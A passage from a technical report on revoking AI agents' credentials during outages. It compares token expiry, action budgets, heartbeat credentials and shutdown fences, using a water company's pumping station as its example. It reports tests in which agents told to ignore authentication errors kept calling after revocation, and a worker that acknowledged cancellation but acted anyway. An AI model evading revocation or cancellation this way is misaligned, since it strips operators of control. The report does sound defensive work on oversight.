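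Cloudflare (2025), one of the hundreds of companies affected, published a timeline of the theft. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August. They spent several days studying how the company stored its support cases, and on 17 August they copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August.

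The systems were online, so a revocation could have taken effect at any time, but it came three days after the copying. A credential expires whether or not anyone notices a theft. If the stolen credential had lasted one day and the thieves had been unable to renew it, they would have lost access well before 17 August. A six-day credential might have lasted long enough for them to do the copying.

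Expiry also disables credentials that nobody remembers to revoke. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, which Google revoked separately. The stolen support cases also contained 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens, which Cloudflare had to find and replace, although it found no sign of misuse.

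A short-lived access token would have helped little if the thieves also had a refresh token, because they could have kept renewing. The lifetime limit has to cover the refresh token too, or renewal has to require something a thief doesn't have. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* set its partners a deadline of 11 May 2026 for several such changes. Each refresh token now works only once, and Salesforce rejects renewal requests from internet addresses that the partner has not listed. A refresh token also expires after 30 days without use. This clears away forgotten tokens but wouldn't stop a thief who kept renewing, because each use restarts the 30 days.

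Other companies are making similar changes. Zendesk, which makes customer-support software, is introducing default lifetimes of 30 minutes for access tokens and 30 days for refresh tokens. Developers have until April 2027 to adopt them, after Zendesk extended the deadline.

### When the issuer stops

Developers have reasons to resist short-lived credentials. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, is moving apps to one-hour access tokens. In *Migrating from non expiring to expiring access tokens*, a thread on its developer forum, one developer objected that some jobs run for hours and that each renewal is another chance to fail, and asked for 24-hour tokens instead. Shopify replied that it had considered industry practice and its security team's advice when choosing the one-hour limit.

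Renewal can also fail for everyone at once. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC and resumed at 21:03, according to the status messages copied in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). It had found a fault in the certificates that let software familiar only with its older root keys, on which trust in all its certificates rests, trust its new ones. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that these certificates, issued in September 2025, lacked a field marking them for use with web servers, which had been compulsory since that June. Let's Encrypt resumed issuing by going back to its older roots, and it could still revoke certificates in the meantime.

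Websites with valid certificates kept working during the halt, but anything that needed a new one had to wait. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations due to Lets Encrypt Outage* (2026) reported that operations on customers' database clusters had problems until issuance resumed.

Six-day certificates had the least time to spare. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing them every two to three days. Certbot, a renewal program, renews certificates of under ten days when half their lifetime is left, or 80 hours for a six-day certificate. mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next* (2026) gives the usual margin for a 90-day certificate as 30 days. For certificates just due for renewal, the halt used up about 3% of the margin for a six-day certificate and about 0.3% for a 90-day one. Eighty hours is enough for most repairs, although mySites.guru, which sells website monitoring, warns that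 six-day certificates leave only "hours". A failure over a long weekend could still use up the margin.

Agents' tokens can have much shorter lifetimes than that. Suppose all the water company's agents hold one-hour tokens and renew them after 30 minutes. When head office's server fails, each agent has between 30 and 60 minutes left. A failure as long as Let's Encrypt's would stop them all, including those with perfect connections, whereas one-day tokens renewed after 12 hours would keep them running. The company should expect such failures. mySites.guru also lists a complete failure of Let's Encrypt's issuing service in July 2025, and users in *Degraded performance post-maintenance?* (2026) reported another disruption in July 2026.

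A credential can also expire when nobody wants it to. Firefox runs an extension only if Mozilla has signed it, and the signature depends on a chain of certificates. On 4 May 2019, one of those certificates expired because Mozilla had not replaced it in time, and Firefox disabled extensions for many users although nothing was wrong with the extensions. Each browser repeated the check only about once a day, so the failure spread gradually, and Mozilla got a replacement certificate to some browsers before their next check. Because Firefox's check failed closed, it also disabled a safeguard, the NoScript extension, which protects Tor Browser users from malicious code on websites.

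The same could happen at the pumping station. A token might have five days left while the certificate for the key that signed it expires tonight. The valve controller would then refuse the token, and unlike most of the browsers in 2019, it might have no connection to receive a replacement. The company therefore has to track the expiry date of every credential in the chain, because the agent stops when the first one expires.

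### What the controller's clock can prove

The bound on exposure includes the clock error. Drift alone adds little, since an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses perhaps a second or two a day, but the error can be far larger if the clock loses power or someone changes it.

Gray and Cheriton identified two dangerous clock errors. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease that the server regards as expired. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may act while the holder still has a valid lease. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. To be safe, the holder can stop using the lease slightly early, by an allowance for clock error.

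At the station, the controller's clock has the same role as the lease holder's clock in Gray and Cheriton's system. If it runs slow, the agent keeps control of the valve for too long. If it runs fast, the controller refuses a valid token. Gray and Cheriton could treat that error as harmless because their workstations could ask for a new lease, but a cut-off agent can't ask for a new token.

A clock reset is worse than clock drift. Suppose the storm also cuts the power, and the controller restarts with its clock at January 2020. A token that expires this Tuesday would then appear to have years left. If the token also has a start time, the controller will reject it as not yet valid, which is safe but locks the agent out. However, a thief who can set the clock could set it to a time between the token's start and end times, then set it back whenever the token was about to expire.

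With a connection, the controller can get the time from a server that signs its answers. Without one, it might use a satellite receiver, but an attacker nearby can jam or imitate ordinary satellite signals. The tablet could also carry a signed time message from head office, but that would only show that the current time is no earlier than the time in the message. The thief could hold the message back for a week. To accept a token safely, the controller needs to know that the token hasn't expired, which an old message can't show.

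A monotonic counter has a similar limit. This is a number in protected memory that the hardware can raise but never lower, even after a restart. The controller can use it to record the latest clock reading, or the serial number of the newest token it has received, and reject anything older. This stops a thief from setting the clock back to last month or reusing a token after the controller has received its replacement. But the counter doesn't advance while the power is off. After a restart, it may show that the time is at least three o'clock on Tuesday, but not whether five minutes or a month has passed since then.

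The controller can measure elapsed time instead of relying on the date. Gray and Cheriton note that a lease can be stated as a duration if the clocks' drift rate has a known limit. The valve's controller could produce a random number and start a timer. The tablet would take the number to head office, which would sign it together with a 24-hour permission. The tablet would then bring the signed permission back. The controller would count the 24 hours from when it produced the number, which must be earlier than the signature. If the thief delayed the signed permission, less of the 24 hours would be left when it arrived.

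This method needs a fresh exchange with head office for every renewal and a timer that keeps running. If the timer stops in a power cut, the controller has to treat the lease as expired. The technician might then have to drive until the tablet gets a signal and come back before the valve will open. A battery inside a sealed controller would prevent most of these trips, unless the thief could open the case.

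### Time alone and time exposed

Even a perfect clock would not remove the conflict between exposure and lockout. The controller still can't tell a valid agent from a revoked one during an outage, so a token with ten hours left lets either one keep working for ten hours. The company can't cut off revoked agents sooner without also locking out valid ones sooner. Renewing tokens more often while the line is up gives valid agents more time when an outage starts, but it gives revoked agents the same extra time.

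With expiring credentials, the company therefore has to decide how long a cut-off agent may work alone, rather than how to reach it. The company can set this time limit in advance, and the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft or the thief blocks every message. The right limit depends on how long outages last and how much harm each permission could do, so permission for the valve may need to expire much sooner than permission for the sensors. A time limit also doesn't restrict how much the agent does before the credential expires.

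## Do heartbeats and limits on the number of actions work better than expiry?

How much an agent can do before its credential expires depends on its speed. Suppose it makes *v* calls a second and its credential lasts *T* seconds. If head office revokes the credential just after a renewal and can't reach the verifier, the agent can still make up to *v* × *T* unauthorised calls. A person who clicks once a second can make 60 calls with a one-minute credential, and a program that makes 100 calls a second can make 6,000. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Vladyslav Parakhin of the login company Okta concludes that agents faster than about ten calls a second should not hold credentials limited by time.

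Many agents are slower than that, because they wait for a language model before each call. In one of the tests described below, five agents together made about four calls a second. But an agent can write a script that makes calls without waiting for the model, and a company can run hundreds of agents at once.

### Counting actions instead of seconds

An action budget limits how many operations an agent can perform with a credential before it must return to the authority. South recommends such limits because expiry works poorly for fast agents and revocation may arrive late.

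Parakhin proves that limits on the number of actions work. Suppose a credential allows *n* calls, and the agent has made *k* of them when head office revokes it. The agent can still make the remaining *n* − *k* calls, which is at most *n*. Then it has to ask head office for a new credential, and head office refuses. A faster agent uses up its calls sooner but doesn't get any more of them. If the revocation comes at a random point, the agent has about half its calls left on average.

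Parakhin compared budgets with three other methods, using ideas from how computer processors keep their copies of shared memory up to date. The main simulation had one agent that updated sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The authority revoked the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | What stops the agent | Most calls after revocation | Simulated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
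| Eager | The authority sends out the revocation | *v* × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Lazy | The agent's credential is due for a periodic check | *v* × (network delay + time between checks) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Lease | The credential expires | *v* × *T* | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Action budget | The budget runs out | *n* | 50 |

The simulated results largely restate the formulas. The agent's speed never varied, so ten runs of each method gave identical numbers. Parakhin also used a network delay of five ticks for the eager method but only one for the lazy method. With a five-tick delay, the lazy method would have allowed 2,800 calls. More importantly, the lease lasted 60 ticks, while an agent with a budget of 50 calls had to return to the authority every half tick. The lease was therefore 120 times longer, which is also the ratio of 6,000 calls to 50, so a lease of half a tick would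 also have allowed 50 calls.

In Parakhin's other two scenarios, at least one other method allowed fewer unauthorised calls than the budget. In a simulated bank, the eager method allowed 15 on average, the lease 30, the budget 32 and the lazy method 35. In the last scenario, a monitor revoked access when agents suddenly sped up. The lazy method allowed 11 calls, the budget 16 and the eager method 108. The lease allowed 2,951, but Parakhin had made it ten times as long as the simulation, so it could not expire before the simulation ended.

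The main advantage of a budget is that nobody needs to know the agent's speed in advance. It also makes longer lifetimes safer. In the previous section's 30-hour storm, a six-day token kept a valid agent working but left a revoked one with access for 29 hours. If the token also allowed only six valve openings, the revoked agent could open the valve at most six times in those 29 hours. A valid agent that opens it twice a day would not reach the limit during the storm. The token still needs an end time, because otherwise a thief could use a remaining opening a year later.

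Each kind of action needs its own budget, or the agent could use its allowance for sensor readings to open the valve. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, keep separate counts for resources such as money and paid calls, and allow no exchange between them without separate authorisation. Even then, a budget limits only the number of actions, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the *n* most damaging ones.

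### When disconnected verifiers keep separate counts

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent keeps its own count and asks for a new budget when it reaches zero. A thief could remove the counting from the agent's software, so the verifier has to do it. This is easy with one valve controller, but several controllers may each keep a separate count.

Suppose the station has three valves, each with its own controller, and the token allows six openings in total. If the storm breaks the links between the controllers, none of them can track how many openings the others have allowed, so each can allow six, for a total of 18. With *m* disconnected verifiers, the limit rises from *n* to *m* × *n*. With eight gateways, the number in the main test by Liu and colleagues, a budget of 50 calls could become 400. Parakhin's proof still holds for each verifier's count, but not for the total.

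Some designs set a spending limit but rely on other software to track the total. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol in which an agent's token can carry a limit of, say, 50 cents. The verifier doesn't add up what the agent has spent, so the software that runs the agent must.

Web encryption has a similar weakness. A returning browser can send data in its first message, and an attacker can copy that message and send it again. *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* quotes a rule that each server must not accept the same message more than once, so an attacker may still succeed once at every server.

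Copying the agent can also multiply its budget. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent with 100 units to spend that produces two modified successors. If each successor inherits the whole budget, together they can spend 200 units. Zhu and Wang instead use a central ledger that divides the unspent amount between the successors and shuts out the original agent in the same step.

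No method of counting lets verifiers that have lost contact with each other enforce a shared limit without sometimes locking out a valid agent. Zhu and Wang prove this with an argument much like Gilbert and Lynch's. Suppose two controllers both know that only one more valve opening is allowed, and then lose contact. If only one of them receives a request, it must allow it, or a valid agent would be locked out. If both receive requests, neither can tell that the other has one too, so both valves open and the limit is exceeded.

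The error can also be hard to spot afterwards. When the controllers reconnect, each has a balance of zero, which looks correct. The company therefore needs a record of every opening as well as the balance.

### Keeping the total within the budget

The simplest remedy is to send every request through one verifier. *TrustBound* (2026) does this for agents' payments by requiring a trusted coordinator to reserve a task's allowance before any work starts. If a task has reserved $300 for a $500 trip and the company then withdraws the allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent some of it. At the station, one controller could operate all three valves. It would keep counting if the outside line failed, but no valve would open if the controller itself broke.

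The company could instead divide the budget before an outage. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter that does this for a database with copies in several places. Each copy holds rights and uses one for every unit it deducts. In one example, a copy starts with 30 rights, gives ten to each of two others and uses five. It can then deduct five more units without contacting the others. Similarly, each of the three valve controllers could hold two openings, and the total would never exceed six.

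The drawback is that a controller may run out of openings while others have some to spare. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) explains that it must then refuse the request or contact another copy that still has rights. Contacting another copy may be impossible during the storm. Equal shares work especially badly when demand is uneven. *Adaptive Two-Level Allocation of a Conserved Capacity Budget* (2026), which is about sharing capacity between sites, points out that equal shares leave the busiest sites short while others have capacity they can't use.

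Taking back unused budget can also lead to overspending. Zhu and Wang give the example of two agents that may each make one payment. The second agent pays. The first sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and gives the first agent's allowance to the second, which spends it. Then the first agent's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the allowance reserved until the payment service proves either that the payment happened or that it no longer can. If the service never answers, that part of the budget is lost. Total spending stayed within the budget when they checked small models of the system and a two-process prototype that they deliberately crashed.

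Programming languages can prevent some of these errors inside a single program. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets and proposes a budget that code can split but not copy. The compiler rejects code that spends the same budget twice. However, any code that can create budgets can still create extra ones.

The company could also put the counter in the tablet, inside a chip that the holder can't alter. The chip would hold the only key that can sign the agent's requests, and it would lower the count before each signature. Every request would then pass through the same counter, so the controllers wouldn't need to contact one another. Each signature would have to cover the controller's name and a random number that the controller supplies, or a thief could use one signature at all three valves. The company would have to pay for the chips and trust that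 thieves can't break into them. If the tablet failed, the agent would lose its remaining budget.

### How heartbeat credentials work

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls it "extremely hard or even impossible" to revoke a token that the receiver checks purely offline, and suggests five-minute tokens as one workaround. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a scheme designed to revoke access in about 40 seconds, even if the verifier has no connection. It relies on heartbeats, which are short signed messages sent at intervals to show that the sender still endorses a permission.

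Deochake designed the scheme for a parent agent that creates child agents to do parts of its work. In his example, a coding agent creates 50 children and then starts introducing security flaws. The operator shuts down the parent, but the children carry on with tokens that last an hour. At the pumping station, the parent could be a supervising agent at head office, with the agent on the tablet as its child.

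The parent starts with a secret identity key. From this it derives a pair of keys for heartbeats, one secret and one public, and a further secret that it uses to derive a key for each child. The child's credential contains

*H*(*hpk*, *id*),

where *hpk* is the parent's public heartbeat key, *id* is the child's name and *H* is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. This ties the child to one parent. The valve controller has to store *hpk* before an outage starts.

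Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second interval. All its children receive the same message of about 168 bytes.

When the child asks to open the valve, the controller sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with a recent heartbeat and returns the result with its credential. An eavesdropper can't reuse the reply, because the controller sends a different number for each request.

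The controller first compares the heartbeat's interval number with its clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. It then checks the parent's signature on the heartbeat, the fingerprint in the credential and the child's signature. For these checks it needs only its clock and the stored key.

The published list of checks omits an essential one, verifying the issuer's signature on the credential itself. The fingerprint uses only public information, so without this check anyone who had intercepted a fresh heartbeat could forge a credential with their own key. Deochake's version for ordinary web tokens begins with a standard token check, which would catch the forged credential.

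To revoke access, the operator stops the parent, and the heartbeats stop with it. If the last heartbeat belongs to the interval that began at noon, the controller accepts it during that interval and the next three, until 40 seconds past noon. In general,

exposure window ≤ *W* + *h* + *ε*,

where *W* is the freshness window of 30 seconds, *h* is the ten-second heartbeat interval and *ε* is the clock error. If the controller's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit becomes 70 seconds.

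For controllers without a reliable clock, Deochake suggests numbering the heartbeats and having the controller accept only numbers slightly higher than the last one used. This doesn't limit how long the exposure lasts if the agent saves heartbeats. An agent with a hundred saved heartbeats could present them one by one months later, provided no other agent had used newer ones at that controller, so it would in effect have a budget of a hundred actions.

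Deochake also proposes revoking one child without the others by no longer sending it heartbeats. But a heartbeat doesn't identify the child it is for, so any other child could pass one on to the revoked child. One of the paper's delivery methods has agents forward heartbeats to one another. To be sure of cutting off one child, the operator has to stop the parent, which cuts off all the children, or tell the controller to refuse that child, which requires a connection.

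### What the heartbeat tests found

Deochake first measured how long a child kept its access after the parent stopped. With heartbeats every two seconds, it kept access for 7.8 seconds, against a calculated maximum of eight. With ten-second heartbeats, it was 39.2 seconds against 40. In another test, a child received one heartbeat and then lost all contact. It passed the check during that interval and the next three, then failed in the fifth. These results mainly confirm that the software follows the formula. In a three-level test, access lasted 8.16 seconds, slightly over the eight-second maximum, perhaps because of measurement delays.

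The checks are fast enough to run before every call. On an Apple M2 computer, a full check took 0.16 milliseconds, and the whole process, including making the heartbeat, took 0.26 milliseconds. The time per check hardly changed when the number of agents rose from 10 to 10,000. A server on the same computer as its test client handled more than 18,000 requests a second. Across five tasks with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the scheme added 0.71% to the total time.

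In a more realistic test, five of these agents kept working after Deochake killed their parent. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the recording ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The paper's chart shows the heartbeat result as zero because it leaves out those 48 calls. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the agents with one-hour tokens would have made about 14,000 calls over a full hour. A budget of five calls per agent would have allowed at most 25 in total.

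Deochake also gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. When the only protection was a set of safety rules in the agent's own software, it made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the agent still followed the instruction and tried ten times, but it had no control over the check, and the verifier refused every call.

The deepest hierarchy had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the top agent, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. The published steps check only one parent's heartbeat, so a sub-worker could continue as long as the worker above it kept signing. The tested version presumably checked every level, since Deochake says the number of signatures to check grows with depth.

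In a simulation of 100 child agents over 100 intervals, lost heartbeats rarely stopped valid agents. The verifier refused 0.15% of valid requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. A child with a recent heartbeat has to miss four in a row before the verifier refuses it, and the chance of that at 10% loss is only 0.01%. Most of the refusals were probably of children that missed their first heartbeat and so had nothing to present. Sending heartbeats by two separate routes cut the refusal rate at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%.

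The simulation assumed that each message is lost independently, as on a busy network, but when a line fails, every heartbeat is lost. Deochake says that valid agents then stop after 40 seconds, and acknowledges that this is too soon for critical work.

### The comparison with expiry

Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten exposure by a factor of 90, from the full life of a one-hour token to 40 seconds. The factor is 7.5 against a five-minute certificate, which the paper also considers, and there is no gain against a 40-second token. For stolen credentials the paper gives a factor of 295, but the thief lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped, so the factor should be about 273.

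The paper's comparison table also lists short-lived certificates as not working offline, because agents have to renew them online. But child agents have to keep receiving heartbeats too. In both cases, the verifier can work offline, but the agent can do so only briefly.

A heartbeat is a very short lease that one message renews for every child. Gray and Cheriton's server similarly broadcast lease renewals for widely used files. Heartbeats take less work than issuing separate tokens. If 1,000 agents had 40-second tokens, the authority would have to issue at least 1,000 new tokens every 40 seconds. With heartbeats, the parent signs one message every ten seconds, and sending it to all 1,000 agents takes about 17 kilobytes a second.

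Because the heartbeats limit exposure, Deochake suggests letting tokens last for 24 hours. This weakens the protection that expiry offers against unnoticed theft. Heartbeats aren't secret, so a thief with the child's key could keep collecting them and use the token all day.

### What works without a connection

Whether heartbeats revoke access offline depends on which link has failed. The table shows how Deochake's 40-second setting and an action budget would work in the four cases from the start of the report. It ignores clock error and assumes that the agent still has a link to head office in case (b).

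| Case | Heartbeats | Action budget counted by one verifier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Only the agent has lost contact | The supplier refuses even a valid agent after 40 seconds | A valid agent can use up its budget; the supplier can still ask head office about a revoked one |
| (b) The service has lost contact | The supplier refuses a revoked agent within 40 seconds and goes on serving a valid one | A revoked agent can use up its budget; a valid one can fetch another |
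| (c) Agent and service have lost contact together | The valve controller refuses valid and revoked agents after 40 seconds | Valid and revoked agents can both use up their budgets |
| (d) The action is local, with no outside verifier | No effect | No effect |

Heartbeats are most useful in case (b). The agent brings recent proof of its permission to a supplier that can't ask head office, much as Must-Staple requires a website to send proof to a browser. When only the agent has lost contact, heartbeats make things worse, because the supplier could have asked head office directly. In the storm, heartbeats lock out the technician's agent within a minute.

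For planned disconnections, Deochake suggests signing heartbeats in advance. The tablet could carry a day's supply, each valid only around its scheduled time. Stopping the parent would have no effect until the supply ran out, so the exposure could last a day, as with a one-day token. Deochake advises keeping the supply to a small multiple of the freshness window, but that would last only a few minutes, too short for a 30-hour storm. The paper also suggests cancelling the supply by changing the heartbeat key, but a disconnected controller wouldn't receive the change.

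A thief who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and an offline controller will accept them until someone tells it to stop trusting the key. Deochake acknowledges this and proposes keeping the heartbeat key in a secure chip. The chip would have to protect the identity key as well, because anyone who had the identity key could derive the heartbeat key and every child's key. An expiry date on the heartbeat key would limit the damage even without a connection.

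In case (d), the company could put a separate controller in front of the old valve motor and combine the two methods. It could load the tablet with a day's heartbeats and have the controller allow six openings during that time. A valid agent could then work through most of the storm, and a revoked one could act for at most a day and open the valve at most six times.

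## How does revocation reach sub-agents and work already under way?

An agent delegates by passing part of its authority to another agent. Suppose the maintenance agent on the tablet asks a testing agent on the station's computer to check valve 2, which requires reading the sensors and opening that valve. The testing agent asks a third agent, on a handheld meter, to look for leaks, which requires only reading the sensors. If head office then withdraws the maintenance agent's permission, the other two agents may keep working.

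The maintenance agent could lend the testing agent its own token, but then the testing agent could also open the other valves and order parts, and the valve controller couldn't distinguish the two agents' requests. South recommends tokens that name both the party who granted the authority and the agent using it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, adds that permissions must never widen from one agent to the next and that companies should limit the length of a delegation chain. Many systems don't work this way yet. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the last service in a chain may be able to identify only the agent that contacted it, not the person who started the request.

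### Narrowing a token with or without the authority

With OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, the maintenance agent sends its token to head office and asks for a narrower one for the testing agent. The testing agent does the same for the agent on the meter. South notes that this keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, but each exchange takes time. Head office issued all three tokens, so it can revoke any of them, but it has to keep track of which token came from which, because the standard lets each system's designers decide whether revoking the first token also revokes the others.

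When the storm cuts the line, the agents can't exchange tokens, so the maintenance agent must either work without help or let another agent use its token.

Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that a holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that can be calculated only with the right key. Head office uses a secret key *K* and the token's identifier to calculate the first code, and each agent that passes the token on adds a limit and calculates a new one:

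*c*₀ = MAC(*K*, identifier)
*c*₁ = MAC(*c*₀, "sensors and valve 2 only")
*c*₂ = MAC(*c*₁, "sensors only")

The maintenance agent holds *c*₀ and gives the testing agent only *c*₁. The testing agent can calculate *c*₂ from this but can't work backwards to *c*₀, so it can't remove the limit to valve 2. The valve controller holds *K*, so it can repeat the calculations from the beginning. It compares its final code with the one it received and checks that the request is within every limit.

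Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so the controller doesn't need to store a secret such as *K*. This is safer at a remote station, where a thief could extract a stored *K* and use it to create new tokens.

With either format, the agents could set up the whole chain during the storm over the station's local network, but head office would know about only the first token. If head office learned at one o'clock that the testing agent's software was faulty, it couldn't put that agent's token on a revocation list, because it wouldn't know the token existed. It could list the first token, whose identifier also appears in the narrowed versions, but once the list got through, the controller would refuse all three agents, including the maintenance agent, which is working properly.

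Expiry still works here because an agent can add limits to a token but not remove them, so every token in the chain stops working by the first token's end time. The agents could also report each delegation once they reconnect. Each narrowed version of a Biscuit has its own identifier, so head office could then revoke the testing agent and the agent below it without affecting the maintenance agent.

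### The proposed remedies

In October 2025, South called revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of tokens narrowed offline, because nobody had a clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down the chain. South listed several standards that might help. The Shared Signals Framework sends news of security events between companies' systems. OpenID Provider Commands lets a login provider instruct a service to end a user's session. The IPSIE working group is writing common requirements so that companies implement such standards the same way. None of this guarantees prompt revocation, so South's fallback is the action budget.

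The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation also invalidate every delegation below it. It suggests tokens that last seconds to minutes and allows a grace period for operations in progress, but prefers fast revocation where the risk is high. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation asks for a kill switch that ends one agent's access in real time without affecting its owner's account or other agents. It also reports that some companies store tokens that last four months for their agents to use.

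Of these remedies, only short lifetimes and action budgets limit a disconnected agent. The others need a working connection to whoever checks the token.

### What happens to a revocation event that can't be delivered

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the Shared Signals Framework as a final standard in September 2025, along with two companion standards that define events for changes to sessions and accounts. In the pumping-station example, head office would be the transmitter and the supplier would be the receiver. On revoking the agent's access, head office would send the supplier a signed event over a connection called a stream.

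An event can be delivered by push or by polling. *RFC 8935* defines push delivery, in which the transmitter sends the event to the receiver's web address and the receiver replies to confirm success or report failure. The IETF's *RFC 8936* defines polling, in which the receiver asks the transmitter for new events. Polling would suit a valve controller that can make outgoing connections but doesn't accept incoming ones. With push delivery, head office would at least notice that an unreachable supplier had not confirmed the event.

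A receiver that goes offline may never get the events it missed. The OpenID Foundation's standard, *SharedSignals* (2025), allows a stream to be enabled, paused or disabled. The transmitter should keep events for a paused stream and send them later, but it may drop some. It keeps none for a disabled stream. A comment on the working group's mailing list, the OpenID Foundation's *Comment created on issue 295* (2025), explains that a transmitter can hold only a limited number of events and that storing them costs money.

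The standard requires a transmitter that has kept several events about the same person or agent to send them in the order they happened, or to send only the latest if it makes the earlier ones obsolete. Otherwise, an old event restoring access might arrive after a newer one withdrawing it.

A supplier that reconnects after a long outage therefore can't assume it will receive every revocation it missed. A revocation list avoids this problem because each list contains all the revocations still in force. The supplier should probably download a full list, or check each token with head office, before it relies on events again. Head office shouldn't treat a success response as proof that the supplier now refuses the token, as the tests by Liu and colleagues showed.

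The standards were still incomplete in late 2026. The OpenID Foundation is writing a stricter profile of the rules for session events so that different companies' products work together. Its February 2026 draft, *caep-interop* (2026), requires transmitters to support both push and polling, and to let receivers request a test event to check that a stream works. The Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened the last review on 27 July, but on 15 September the working group decided to revise the draft and restart the review. The new reviews and the vote take 89 days, so the profile could not become final before mid-December. Another group is developing "transaction tokens" for delegation chains, but few systems used them as of March 2026.

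### Work that outlives its credential

Some work may continue even after a revocation reaches every service. Many services check permission when they accept a job and not again when they carry it out. An agent may have put a message in a queue, scheduled a job for the weekend, reserved a part or obtained a second token before head office revoked the first.

Zhu and Wang illustrate this with a worker shared by two parties. In a pumping-station version of their example, an ordering agent at the supplier buys parts for the water company's maintenance and stores departments, each of which has authorised it separately. The maintenance agent reserves a pump and leaves a message in the supplier's queue to complete the purchase overnight. Head office then finds a fault in the maintenance agent, so head office cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that the agent's process has ended.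 All three steps succeed, but at midnight the ordering agent picks up the message and buys the pump.

Cancellation can't be relied on to stop work already under way. Under both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for passing work between agents, a cancellation is only an attempt to stop the task. Zhu and Wang think this is unavoidable, because a remote job may already be past the point where it can be stopped.

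A proposed shutdown procedure also covers the leftover work. Each original authorisation has a numbered period called an epoch. Suppose the maintenance department's authorisation is in epoch 7. Head office records in a single step that epoch 7 has ended, and from then on nobody can issue, extend or delegate a permission under it. Ending the epoch doesn't stop the overnight purchase, because the queued message already has its authorisation from epoch 7.

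Every service therefore also has to install a fence, a permanent rule to refuse any new action under epoch 7. The supplier records the fence in the same log as its orders, so the order of entries shows whether the purchase or the fence came first, and nobody has to compare the supplier's clock with head office's. If the supplier accepted the purchase before the fence, the purchase stands and the supplier has to issue a signed receipt for it. Otherwise, the supplier refuses it.

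Messages between services must be tracked separately. Suppose the supplier reports that it has nothing left to send and its warehouse reports that it has no jobs. A moment later, the supplier sends the warehouse a job. Both reports were true when made, but neither includes that message. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique number and list those already sent when the epoch ends. Each listed message must then be accepted as part of a known job, refused by a fence or allowed to expire under an enforced deadline. They match individual numbers instead of totals, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out in a total.

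### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker process scheduled an action under the old epoch before the controller intervened. The worker then acknowledged a cancellation but attempted the action anyway. Two further cases tested whether the fence survived a restart and whether it stopped a process that had loaded its records before the shutdown.

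| What the controller did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and ended the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, ended the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Ended the epoch, installed a fence, then restarted from saved records | 1 | Refused |
| Ended the epoch and installed a fence while another process held old records | 1 | Refused |

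The worker followed the same sequence in the first three rows, so the fence must have caused the refusals. Ending the epoch alone did not affect an action the worker had already scheduled.

All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checking program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error. But the experiment was small and ran locally, without network requests or a real supplier, queue or agent protocol. The actions were harmless entries in a file. The researchers also chose the cases and specified the correct outcomes beforehand, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its design, but not how often late actions happen in practice or whether commercial services could provide the necessary fences and receipts.

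### Stopped, not stopped or indeterminate

The most useful part of the design may be the way it reports results. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on a shutdown:

- **Stopped** ("quiescent") means that every listed service has installed its fence, and that the records account for every job, earlier action and message under the old epoch.
- **Not stopped** means that there is evidence of something still active, such as an open job or a message that nobody has acknowledged.
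- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing is known to be still active.

If one service has an open job and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not stopped", because the open job alone rules out success. Waiting or retrying never changes either of the last two verdicts to "stopped".

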